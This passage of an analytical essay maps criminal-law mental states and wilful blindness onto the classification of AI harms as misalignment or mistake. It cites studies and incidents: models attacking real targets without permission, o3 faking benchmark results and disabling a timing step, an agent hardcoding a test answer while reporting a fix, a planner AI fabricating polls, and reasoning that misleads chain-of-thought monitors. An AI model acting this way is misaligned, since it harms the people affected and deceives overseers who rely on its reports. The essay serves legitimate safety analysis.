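| 30% | Recklessness, unless something justified the risk | Mistake, if "know" requires near certainty | Misalignment, if the designers would reject such a gamble |
| 2% | Recklessness if the risk was still substantial and unjustifiable | Mistake | Mistake if the designers would accept the risk, otherwise misalignment |
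| It never considered the risk | Negligence, if it should have noticed | Mistake | Misalignment if a trained habit of skipping checks caused the loss, mistake if nothing available to the agent revealed the danger |

The Code doesn't give a percentage for practical certainty, but 99% would presumably count. At 30%, the verdict depends on the agent's reasons. Saving an hour would not justify the risk, but stopping an attacker who was already deleting the records might. At 2%, the size of the possible loss matters more, so the risk could be substantial if the agent might destroy every customer's records, but not if it might only lose a test file.

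If an agent believes the risk is 2% when the logs in front of it make 30% the reasonable estimate, it is aware of a small risk but has failed to notice a large one. A person in its place could be negligent even if a 2% risk was too small for recklessness.

The short definition, as worded, groups the 30% gambler with the agent that never thought about the risk. That is hard to accept, because the gambler had the relevant information and chose to go ahead. If "knowingly" instead covered any risk the agent was aware of, the 2% case would become misalignment too, and almost every action carries some small risk that a capable agent could name. A two-way rule needs a threshold somewhere between these cases, and Shah and colleagues do not provide one.

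They also do not discuss an agent that knowingly does a small wrong and accidentally causes a large harm. Suppose the agent deletes what it believes is another team's test data, knowing that it has no permission, and the data turns out to be the customer records. If a person would have committed a lesser offence had the facts been as they believed, the Code still allows a conviction, but only at the lesser offence's grade. Google DeepMind's rule has no equivalent provision, so an investigator would have to decide whether to classify the small wrong or the large harm.

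The Code also requires less certainty for knowledge of existing facts than of future results. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it is false. (Courts reason similarly about wilful blindness, in which people avoid confirming what they suspect.) Whether Claude Mythos 5's targets were real was an existing fact, so the model's knowledge would depend largely on whether it sincerely believed that they were simulated. Anthropic doubted that it did. If the belief was sincere, the model lacked knowledge, however weak its reasons. It could still have been reckless if it was also aware of a substantial chance that it was wrong.

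### Harms that the agent foresees but doesn't want

A person causes harm with purpose when they want it, and with knowledge when they merely expect it. According to the doctrine of double effect, this difference can make an action morally permissible. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) summarises the doctrine's conditions: the agent must intend the good effects, the agent must not intend the bad effects either as a goal or as a means, and the good must outweigh the bad.

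The trolley problem is the usual illustration. Most people think it reasonable to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one man. They are less willing to accept this if the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the man. In both cases the person at the lever foresees one death and prevents five, but in the loop case hitting the man is the means of saving the five.

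English law gives the distinction less weight when a harm is nearly certain. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father had killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface, and the prosecution did not claim that he had wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jurors that they could infer intention if the father had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. It held that a jury may find intention in such cases, known as *oblique intent*, only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. In the Code's terms, the trial judge had accepted recklessness where the law required something close to knowledge.

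American tort law, which decides who must pay compensation, has a similar rule. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes a standard summary of it, which says that the law treats a person who goes ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain "as if he had in fact desired to produce the result".

Google DeepMind's short definition doesn't distinguish between wanting a harm and foreseeing it. That is reasonable when the question is whether the agent disregarded its developer, but the difference matters when choosing a remedy. An agent that expects to destroy the records but would rather keep them will probably accept a harmless way to finish the migration. An agent that wants them gone has no reason to accept that alternative and may look for a way around any block.

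### Testing for intention with a causal model

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose a formal test that separates these two agents. An agent chose an action in order to bring about an outcome if a different action would have been at least as good for the agent had it brought about the same outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this test. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

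The migration gives a version with numbers. The agent can migrate now or wait. Let *F* be 1 if the new format is ready by the deadline and *R* be 1 if the records are lost, with both 0 otherwise. The agent cares a lot about the deadline and a little about the records:

*U = 10F − 2R*

Migrating meets the deadline and has a 99% chance of destroying the records, while waiting does neither. The two outcomes lie on separate causal paths:

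*migrate → F → U*

*migrate → R → U*

The expected value of migrating is 10 − 2 × 0.99 = 8.02, and the value of waiting is 0. The test changes the outcomes of waiting one at a time.

| What waiting would now bring about | Value of waiting | Did the agent intend this outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline is met | 10 | Yes, because waiting is now better than migrating |
| The records are lost with 99% probability | −1.98 | No, because the agent would still migrate |

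The agent is almost sure that it will destroy the records, but doesn't intend to. The full definition also covers agents with several reasons for acting. It uses the smallest set of outcomes that would make another action at least as good, so an investigator can't count the lost records as intended by grouping them with the deadline.

Now suppose the disk is full and the agent deletes the records to make room for the new format. The paths become a single chain, in which losing the records makes it possible to meet the deadline. If the records were certain to disappear even if the agent waited, the space would be free and the deadline would be met anyway. Waiting would then be as good as migrating, so the agent intended to destroy the records, even though it would have preferred to keep them.

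Ward and colleagues say their test captures *direct intent*, a term they take from Hal Ashton's work on defining intent for algorithms. Ashton's *indirect intent* covers the almost certain side effects of whatever an agent directly intends, and is similar to oblique intent in English law. The loss of the records falls under direct intent if it is a means to the agent's goal, and under indirect intent if it is such a side effect. Ashton also requires the agent to foresee that its action could cause the outcome, so neither kind covers a harm the agent never considered.

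The test's answer can depend on how someone draws the diagram, a weakness that would matter in a real investigation. In the loop version of the trolley problem, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the person at the lever intends the man's death if the diagram has a single variable for it. If the diagram has separate variables for the trolley hitting him and for his death, the person intends only the collision. A developer could similarly argue that its agent intended to free disk space by deleting a table, but not to lose the records in it. A single variable is more appropriate if the agent could not imagine one event happening without the other, so the investigator would still need to know what the agent believed.

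Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. They prove that it agrees with the belief-based version if the agent acts optimally however conditions change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. In the migration case, investigators could tell some copies of the agent that the new format was already running and others that the records were already gone, and see which copies stopped. But real agents may break the assumption, as Claude Mythos 5's momentum suggests. A copy that carried on from momentum after learning that the new format was running would appear not to have cared about the deadline, even if it had.

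### The compound with unexpected properties

Shah and colleagues imagine asking an AI system to design a novel compound, which turns out to be as destructive as ice-nine, the fictional material in a Kurt Vonnegut novel, though the system did not foresee this. The true causal diagram has one path from the design to the useful property and another to the destruction, just as the migration leads both to the new format and to the lost records. Unlike in the migration case, the system's picture of the world lacks the path to the harm. They say that such cases would generally be mistakes, because the reason for the harm is in the environment.

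A prosecutor would ask whether the system should have known about the path. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug to a heart patient, sincerely believing it is safe. The literature he had received contained a warning, but he was too lazy to read it. They argue that one should judge him by the probability of harm he would have assigned if he had read it. If published research warned about compounds of this type and the system could have looked it up, its failure to do so resembles the doctor's. If nobody could have known about the path, a person in the system's position would not even be negligent.

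Both versions are mistakes under the short definition, but they call for different remedies. A developer could make the careless system search for known hazards before proposing a design. That search wouldn't help with the blameless system, so the developer would have to rely on cautious testing of the compound itself. Similarly, now that scientists have published warnings about mirror life, an AI system that designed a mirror organism without checking for hazards would be harder to excuse.

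The example is also easy because the system suspects nothing. Suppose it noticed a 30% chance that the compound would be destructive, but recommended making it anyway. The destructive property would still be a fact about the environment, but the willingness to take the risk would be inside the system. Anyone applying the precise definition would have to decide which of the two was the reason for the harm.

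### Recklessness and negligence in models

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest how a court could apply the upper levels to a machine without settling what its mind is like. To show purpose, the court would look for evidence that the system monitored its surroundings for ways to make the outcome more likely and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. To show knowledge, it would look for evidence that the system was disposed to say yes when asked if the outcome was practically certain, to act as if it was, and to change its plans on learning that it wasn't. Recklessness requires similar dispositions, but towards an outcome of middling probability.

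An investigator could try this on the migrating agent by pausing copies just before the command and asking each for the chance of losing the records. Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggest that a capable model's answers would fit its decisions fairly well. But an agent that answers 30% may not have considered the risk until it was asked, in which case its failure was negligence. The investigator would therefore also need evidence that the agent considered the risk in the original run, such as a line in its reasoning or a search for backups that it abandoned.

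An agent can be reckless without having a false belief or a hostile goal. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) shows that two agents with the same beliefs and values can choose differently because of their attitudes to risk. It compares two bets on a fair coin. One wins 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails, and the other wins 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so an agent that cares only about averages would be indifferent between them, but most people would refuse the second.

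An agent trained to maximise its average score might therefore estimate the risk to the records correctly, agree with its developer about how bad the loss would be, and still take a gamble the developer would refuse. More information wouldn't change its choice, and treating it as an adversary would misdescribe the problem. The developer would have to change the agent's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss ways to do this, including direct instructions and training on examples of people's choices.

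Negligence is the only level that doesn't require the person to be aware of any risk, so it needs an outside standard. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes using the standard that courts apply to people. A reasonable person is more careful than the average person, who might occasionally text while driving. The standard makes no allowance for habitually erratic people. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's land, ignored repeated warnings that it could catch fire, and said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire, and the court held him to the care of a prudent man rather than to his own best judgement. Under the modern Code, his remark would suggest recklessness, because he had heard the warnings and decided to take the risk.

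Rane argues that researchers should measure the types of mistakes a model makes as well as the number, including whether people could understand them and limit the damage. Forgetting to back up a database is a familiar human error, and companies have procedures for catching it. A model might make stranger errors that those procedures don't cover.

A reasonable human may not always be the right comparison. An agent can read thousands of lines of logs in seconds, so it may be fair to expect it to notice a warning that an engineer would miss. But it may have no access to something everyone in the office knows, such as that the backup server failed last week. A developer could instead compare the agent with a careful system that has the same information and tools. That would also help separate negligence from the missing context that Shah and colleagues describe.

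### Should the law look at a model's state of mind at all?

One objection to borrowing these levels is that criminal law assigns blame, whereas Google DeepMind's rule is for choosing remedies. *Law-Following AI* says the modern legal system "always aims its commands at human beings", and some parts of the Code make sense only for blaming humans. The Code treats carelessness as criminal only if it is a gross deviation, presumably because prison is a severe penalty for an ordinary slip. A developer has no reason to wait for a gross deviation before retraining a model.

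But the levels also help predict future behaviour. A person who wanted to cause a harm may try again another way, while a person who overlooked it will usually stop once someone points it out. These predictions matter to a developer whether or not anyone deserves blame.

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin object to using an AI's state of mind even in court. They argue that the law considers what people actually thought mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making online threats was at least reckless about whether others would find the messages threatening, because a purely objective standard would also deter lawful speech. AI programs have no liberty to protect, and a law that required intent could let companies avoid liability by using programs that have no intentions.

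Ayres and Balkin would therefore have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care. If a language model invents a list of crimes that someone supposedly committed, they would compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. In the migration case, a court would mainly ask whether the company acted reasonably when it let an agent alter the only copy of its records, and would give much less weight to the agent's own estimate of the risk.

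This is a strong argument about compensation, because customers who lost their data shouldn't have to prove what was in a model's activations. Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024 that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. Later evidence that capable models have something like degrees of belief makes that contrast less sharp, but their argument from liberty doesn't depend on the contrast. The argument doesn't solve the developer's problem, because a company that has compensated its customers still has to work out what to fix.

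Other legal scholars would use evidence about the AI system while keeping responsibility with people. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight and its safety features for the standard of care. They then map how the system, its developers and its users contributed to the harm, so that a court can divide the fault among the people involved. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should, for a particular purpose, treat an AI's conduct as intentional without making the AI a legal person. Under either approach, a court would want some of the same evidence as a developer investigating an incident.

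Abbott and Sarch consider whether the law could go further and punish the AI itself. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace. In 2015, Swiss police seized it along with its purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Abbott and Sarch focus mainly on harder cases, where an AI does something that would be a crime for a person and nobody behind it is identifiably guilty. They argue that punishing the AI could be coherent in such cases, because corporations can already be guilty of crimes and because the law could treat an AI as showing insufficient regard for people's interests if it is able to take account of them but fails to.

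They nevertheless conclude that punishing AI is not justified, because it would be costly and require radical legal changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with wider civil liability. Their tests for purpose and knowledge don't depend on punishment, so a developer could still use them. They also suggest treating an AI as reckless if its developers were reckless in building it, an idea adapted from a doctrine about what corporations collectively know. That test might produce fair verdicts, but a developer couldn't use it to learn why the agent ran the command.

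### Would a graded scale serve developers better?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner provide a continuous measure, which they call the degree of blameworthiness. It compares the action with an alternative and makes an allowance for the alternative's extra cost. When the alternative is safer and costs more, the measure is

*blameworthiness = (P(harm | action) − P(harm | alternative)) × (N − extra cost) / N*

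The larger the number *N*, the less the cost counts as an excuse. Suppose *N* is 10 and a backup would remove all risk to the records at a cost of 1. Migrating without a backup then scores 0.891 if the agent put the risk at 99%, 0.27 at 30% and 0.018 at 2%. A graded score avoids a sharp threshold between misalignment and mistake. It also handles cases in which harm is likely whatever the agent does. Ward and colleagues borrow an example from Ashton in which a robot surgeon operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery but would certainly die without it. The surgeon's score is zero because refusing to operate would not have made death less likely.

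The score is less helpful for the agent that never considered the risk. It is zero if it is calculated from the agent's own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow it to be calculated from the probability the agent should have assigned to the risk. If that was 30%, the score is 0.27, the same as for the agent that saw the risk and gambled. The score reflects how bad the decision was but not whether the agent noticed the risk, which a developer would need to know to choose a remedy.

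Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, grade whole systems instead of single actions. They propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence, then averaging the five scores to decide how much oversight it needs. They say nobody has validated this approach yet. The average can hide a low score for foresight, the quality that matters most here. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest of five levels, although it couldn't anticipate the harm it might cause. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scores when choosing restrictions, which partly solves the problem.

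The four levels of the Code would probably be more useful to a developer than either measure, because each suggests a different response.

| Level | What the agent would probably do next | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Look for another way to cause the harm | Restrict its access and monitor it as an untrusted insider |
| Knowledge | Accept the harm again, unless a harmless route is as good | Prohibit the action explicitly and retrain how the agent weighs harm to others |
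| Recklessness | Take similar gambles | Limit the risks it may take, and require a backup or a person's approval |
| Negligence | Stop once it notices the risk | Give it better information and make it check before acting |

The AI Security Institute's replays of the Mythos 5 attack fit the second row fairly well. An explicit ban mostly stopped the model, but facts about the maintainer did not. A model that wanted to harm the maintainer would have had more reason to look for a way around the ban, and if the model had overlooked the harm, learning those facts should have changed its behavior.

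More levels also mean more boundaries to dispute, and the evidence may be too weak to place an incident precisely. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probability estimate can change with the reasoning it has just written. So replays might show that an agent usually puts the risk at about 30%, but not whether it believed 30% or 2% when it destroyed the records. When investigators can't tell, the safer choice is to apply the remedies for both levels, much as Shah and colleagues recommend for harms that fall into more than one of their four areas.

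A third category would help most in the middle of the scale. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company without checking whether it had permission, and Anthropic called this reckless. Under a rule with only two categories, a developer has to treat such an agent as either an adversary or a system that lacked information, but the most direct remedy is to make it stop and check.

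## What if training taught the model not to know?

A developer can tell a careless agent to check before it acts, but this won't help much if training has produced an agent that believes there is nothing to check. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that trades stocks. Its developers reward it for making money and penalise it when they catch it insider trading, which means profiting from confidential information. Training may then select for a system that comes to "honestly believe" its trades are morally legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent part. On an ordinary reading of the short definition, this system is making a mistake, but Shah and colleagues count it as misaligned.

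### How selection could produce the belief

Training could teach a system to deceive itself without the system ever deciding to. Suppose an insider trade earns the system 10 points, getting caught loses it 50, and overseers look for fraud partly by reading its reasoning. The table compares three habits the system might have early in training, using invented detection rates.

| Habit | Chance of getting caught | Average reward |
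|---|---|---|
| Trade only on public information | 0% | 4 |
| Use a confidential tip and write about hiding it | 30% | 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5 |
| Use the tip and describe the trade as ordinary research | 5% | 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.5 |

Training makes the third habit more common because it scores highest. But a system that believes its own description would earn the same 7.5 as one that lies skilfully. Sincere belief would score higher only if lying leaves traces, such as contradictory answers when overseers ask about a trade. Training would therefore push hardest towards false belief when overseers are good at detecting lies but bad at detecting fraud.

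Forgetting could develop in the same way. If a long-running agent writes the summaries that replace its history, training could favour summaries that leave out the tip. The agent would then have no record of where its idea came from, and a probe of its later activations might find nothing.

Some evidence suggests that training can give a model a belief it didn't choose. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models in the role of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. The beliefs persisted when the researchers removed this role or made the model a standard assistant, although the effect shrank to 44–88% of its original size. Models trained to believe they were worthless were also less likely to state a need of their own in unrelated tasks. But these were beliefs about the self, and the training text expressed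 reactions that fitted them, whereas the trader would have to arrive at its belief through reward.

### The city planner

In another of the paper's scenarios, an AI system helping to plan a city wants every neighbourhood to have the same layout. It persuades the planners to adopt this design, fabricates polls showing public support, and hides negative feedback. It knows most people wouldn't like the plan, but believes they would agree "if they knew better".

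The planner knows much more than the trader. It knows that it is deceiving people to bring about something they don't want, just as a person who forges a poll for the public good knows that the poll is forged. It lacks only the belief that the result is harmful, so whether it "knowingly causes harm" depends on whose idea of harm counts. The 2026 restatement of the rule avoids this problem by referring to the user's intent instead.

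The scenario is less clear about what the planner believes. Shah and colleagues list, as one possible cause, the system's knowledge that people would object if they had all the relevant information. That fits with people agreeing "if they knew better" only if knowing better means having better judgement rather than more facts. The difference would matter to a developer, because evidence that informed people object might correct a system that expects them to agree, but would add nothing new for one that already knows they would object.

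### Wilful blindness in law

Courts have long dealt with people who arrange not to know something. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute over a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, copied all but the cosmetic features of a fryer made by its competitor SEB. It copied an overseas model, and its chief executive knew that such models usually don't carry US patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer whether it could sell its fryer, without mentioning that the fryer was a copy. The Court could think of no reason for withholding this except to be able to deny knowledge later.

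The Court held that wilful blindness can satisfy a requirement of knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning it. Indifference to a known risk isn't enough. Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that someone who thinks a fact highly probable may still conclude that it is false.

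Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, agrees that wilful ignorance isn't a kind of knowledge, and asks when it is as culpable as knowledge. In his main example, the head of a car company suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. Advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never mention the matter again.

Sarch's basic account is broader than the Court's. It requires a sufficiently serious suspicion, which could be as low as 30–40%, and a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps to find out. Not all such ignorance is as bad as knowledge. *Review of Criminally Ignorant* explains that Sarch considers the two equally culpable when the person culpably violates a duty to reasonably inform themselves. A journalist who avoids learning a source's name to protect the source would presumably have a justification.

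Yaffe (2018) defends the legal principle differently, arguing that someone who fails to inquire can show as much disregard for other people's interests as someone who knowingly commits the crime. This suggests a test for the trading system. Its developers could tell it that its trades are illegal and see whether it stops. If it carries on with a new justification, its false belief probably didn't cause the fraud.

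### Who took the deliberate step?

The trading system's ignorance has three possible authors, and the two legal conditions apply to them differently.

| | Was there a suspicion that the trades were illegal? | Was there a deliberate step to avoid finding out? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Perhaps not, if its belief is sincere | Only if it chose to skip a check or hide information from itself |
| The training process | No, because it has no beliefs | No, because it only adjusts weights to raise the reward |
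| The developer | Yes, if engineers thought the profits looked suspicious | Yes, if they then chose not to audit the trades |

The model's entry is uncertain because Shah and colleagues suggest that part of the system may track whether overseers will catch a given trade. That would be odd in a system with no suspicion. But a system could predict which trades attract a penalty without any idea why, just as a dog can learn to stay off the sofa only when its owner is home.

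The closest human case in Sarch's book is a host who dislikes a guest with a seafood allergy. Without the host realising it, this dislike keeps them from considering that the salad dressing might contain seafood, so they don't check. Sarch classes this as negligence because the host never suspected anything, although he argues that the law should treat some cases of motivated ignorance as recklessness. A sincere trading system would be in a similar position, except that its developers supplied the motive by rewarding profit.

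The developer is the only one of the three that could clearly meet both conditions. Sarch also argues that if employees culpably keep others in a company ignorant, the law can attribute the missing knowledge to the company. This would help a court assign responsibility but wouldn't settle how to classify the harm. If the engineers wanted the fraud, the fraud wouldn't go against the developer's intent, so it wouldn't be misalignment under Google DeepMind's rule.

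### Experiments on motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion chosen in advance. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether reward could produce it in Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. In one setting, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In four others, they rewarded a preference for risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs, or delayed payoffs. After each of ten rounds of training, they used written principles to tell the model to do the opposite.

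The models increasingly disobeyed these principles and reinterpreted them to justify doing so. One argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to social change. The same thing happened with harmless preferences, so the cause seems to be the conflict between training and instructions rather than a general turn towards harm.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. Its score was within one point of a human rating in 46 of 50 cases. However, Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. Their main prompt for the four preference settings also asked the model to state its preferred answer before working through the principles, which invites rationalisation. With a stricter prompt, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

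The reasoning could also mislead a monitor. An untrained copy of Llama 3 8B sometimes recognised a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. This happened more often as the monitored model's training progressed. Gemini made this error much less often, at most twice in about 60 cases. Howe and Carroll point out that a model might sincerely believe its distorted reasoning. Its chain of thought would then accurately record that reasoning but still mislead the reader.

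In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used training instead of a prompt to make OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b follow a short constitution, which included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through this stage, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a version that had never learned the constitution. By the end, the two rates were about the same.

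Their reasoning differed, however. In 92% of its harmful answers, the model with the constitution first argued that its rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The version without the constitution did this in only 34%, and often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. A model that argues about a rule has the rule in mind, even if it believes its own argument. The version without the constitution more closely resembles a trader that has forgotten the fraud. In this experiment, therefore, the training meant to improve the model's character produced clearer evidence of knowledge.

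Khursheed and colleagues also tried reminding the model of its constitution, either in its instructions or at the start of its reasoning. Neither reminder brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level. If missing information had caused the harmful answers, the reminders should have worked better.

Instructions can have a similar effect without further training. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), models with a business mandate identified the same risks as models without one but rated them as less severe. If the mandate had only made them more willing to accept danger, their severity ratings should have stayed the same. But the models might have written what they thought their employer wanted to hear rather than what they believed.

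### Is the conflicting information still inside the model?

In Howe and Carroll's experiments, the principles were in the prompt, so the model always had access to them. The researchers didn't examine the model's activations, but they suggest probes as a possible remedy for misleading reasoning.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked inside three small models that nobody had trained to break a rule. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in favour of one answer, and selected cases where the chain of thought never mentioned the hint. At the end of the reasoning, probes could identify the hinted answer with over 86% accuracy in the Qwen and Gemma models, and less reliably in Llama.

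Probes couldn't read the information equally well throughout the reasoning. In one example with Qwen, a probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. An investigator who sampled only the middle might wrongly conclude that the model no longer held information about the hint. Before the model had written anything, other probes predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer and rationalise it, with an AUROC of 65–82%.

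These results make it plausible that a model could rationalise a trade while carrying information about the trade's real cause. They don't show that a model trained over many rounds to ignore a rule would retain that rule. The probes also recovered the hint in cases where the model didn't follow it, so the hint could be active without being used.

### The price of including the training process

The precise definition covers the trading system even if no such information remains, because Shah and colleagues use a notion of knowledge that "includes both the AI system and its training process". The reward for undetected fraud is an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse, and an engineer could find that reward by reading the reward function. This definition suits a developer, because telling the system the truth might not work and the reward would need to change anyway.

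The drawback is that "knowledge" no longer needs a knower. The training process has no representation of fraud, legality or the developer's wishes. Saying the system knew because its training contained the cause is like saying a child knew a map was wrong because the printer had used bad data. This view also brings back the problem of the misprinted drug dose, since that error came from training too.

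A developer could separate the two cases by counting a false belief as misalignment only if training favoured it for helping the system avoid correction. That would include the trader's false belief, which survives because it helps the system earn rewards its overseers would have withheld, but not the misprint, which survives because nobody corrected it. One sign of such training would be errors that consistently favour the rewarded action, like the invalid reasons Claude Mythos 5 gave for continuing its attack. A misprinted dose would not produce this pattern. The criterion does not attribute beliefs to the training process, but investigators would need access to the training records to apply it with much confidence.

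### Agents that skip a check

Some agents could easily find out whether an action is harmful and don't. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes measuring what a company knows by how cheaply and reliably it could establish a fact. For a method that takes time *T* and has error rate *ε*, the score is

*S = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)*

Here *τ* is a reference time that depends on the context. The company's score is the score of its best available method, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold. Perrier suggests that if the company avoided a quick, inexpensive query that would have revealed the fact, this could support a finding of wilful blindness.

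Suppose a trading agent can search its firm's list of forbidden shares in two seconds, with a 5% error rate. If *τ* is 60 seconds, the score is 0.92. If the only option were a two-day legal review, the score would be close to zero. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a check was available. But wilful blindness also requires a suspicion and a deliberate choice not to check. The score is 0.92 whether or not the agent suspected anything, and an agent with fast search tools would score highly on thousands of facts it had no reason to look up.

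*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested that choice more directly. Four models had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. The prompt stated the probability of a problem, so the models had reason to suspect one. When the evidence was offered as a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%.

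The point penalty for inspecting was a major reason the models skipped it. In a smaller set of scenarios, all four models always inspected when doing so carried no penalty and created no obligations. When inspecting carried a 60-point penalty, against a reward of 100 for successful deployment, the rates fell to between 18% and 72%. Skipping can be sensible under these rules, because a failed deployment loses 150 points and a cancelled one scores zero. If inspection reliably prevents failure, it is worth up to 150 points times the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%. But in the main test, raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points, so the models weren't simply following this calculation.

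Tafveez also tested whether models avoided evidence because of what they might have to do about it. When evidence was free, warning o3 that a finding would require fixes and might delay or cancel the deployment reduced its inspection rate from 100% to 40%. With the duty to fix problems but no threat of cancellation, o3 inspected 86% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspected every time in both conditions.

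Tafveez concludes that models were generally not avoiding the burden of knowing, and none of the models' explanations for skipping checks suggested strategic ignorance. Those explanations are weak evidence, since the models often cited factors that had little effect on their choices. Sarch's basic account also doesn't require any particular motive. The head of the car company would be wilfully ignorant even if he only wanted to save money for his headquarters. A model that skips a check it could reasonably run, after reading that a problem is 70% likely, could meet the same conditions, although the Supreme Court might require more active avoidance.

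If developers read "knowingly" to include wilful blindness, such a model would be misaligned under the short definition, while the sincere trading system would still be making a mistake. The experiment also suggests that the remedy depends on why an agent skips a check. Making the check free should help an agent that skips it because of the cost, but o3 often declined free evidence that threatened the deployment. For an agent like that, the developer would have to run the check automatically and block the action until the result came back.

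## Is reward hacking done knowingly?

Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a function that calculates delivery charges. In one test, the correct charge for an order is £12.50, but the function returns £9. The model adds a line that returns £12.50 for that order instead of finding the fault. The test passes and the model reports that the function works, but the shop still undercharges its other customers.

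This is reward hacking, also known as specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that scores highly on an evaluation but wasn't intended by the model's developers or users. The definition has no condition on what the model knew, and the model could have added the line in any of three states of mind.

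| What the model thinks | Short definition | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The extra line is a real fix | Mistake | Making it look again at what it wrote |
| The line isn't a real fix, but the developer only wants the test to pass | Mistake | Telling it clearly what the developer wants |
| The developer would object | Misalignment | A ban, if it obeys bans, or else a change to its training or its options |

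Under the precise definition, the hack is misalignment in all three cases if rewards for passing tests caused it, as with the trading system's fraud. The model's state of mind matters under the short definition and the 2026 restatement.

### Models that don't notice

Early AI systems that hacked their rewards could not have known what they were doing. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners with no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to play.

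Language models know far more, but they can still lose sight of a task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2 Thinking was given some practice problems and asked to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at maths in general. Kimi often just copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The paper attributes the copying to poor judgement. That is the most natural explanation, but the repeated question also hinted that someone would object, so it might have stopped a model that had thought copying was acceptable.

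One METR task allowed only a few types of operation, but models often used forbidden ones and scored very well. METR couldn't tell whether the models had learned to do this for the score or had forgotten the rule, so it left the task out of its count of reward hacks.

### Asking o3 about its own hacks

In its best-known example, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, so o3 wrote code that searched the software's memory for that answer and returned it. The code also disabled a step the software needed to time the program properly.

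METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. The same model may therefore hack knowingly in one task and in good faith in another, so an investigator can't settle the question for the model as a whole.

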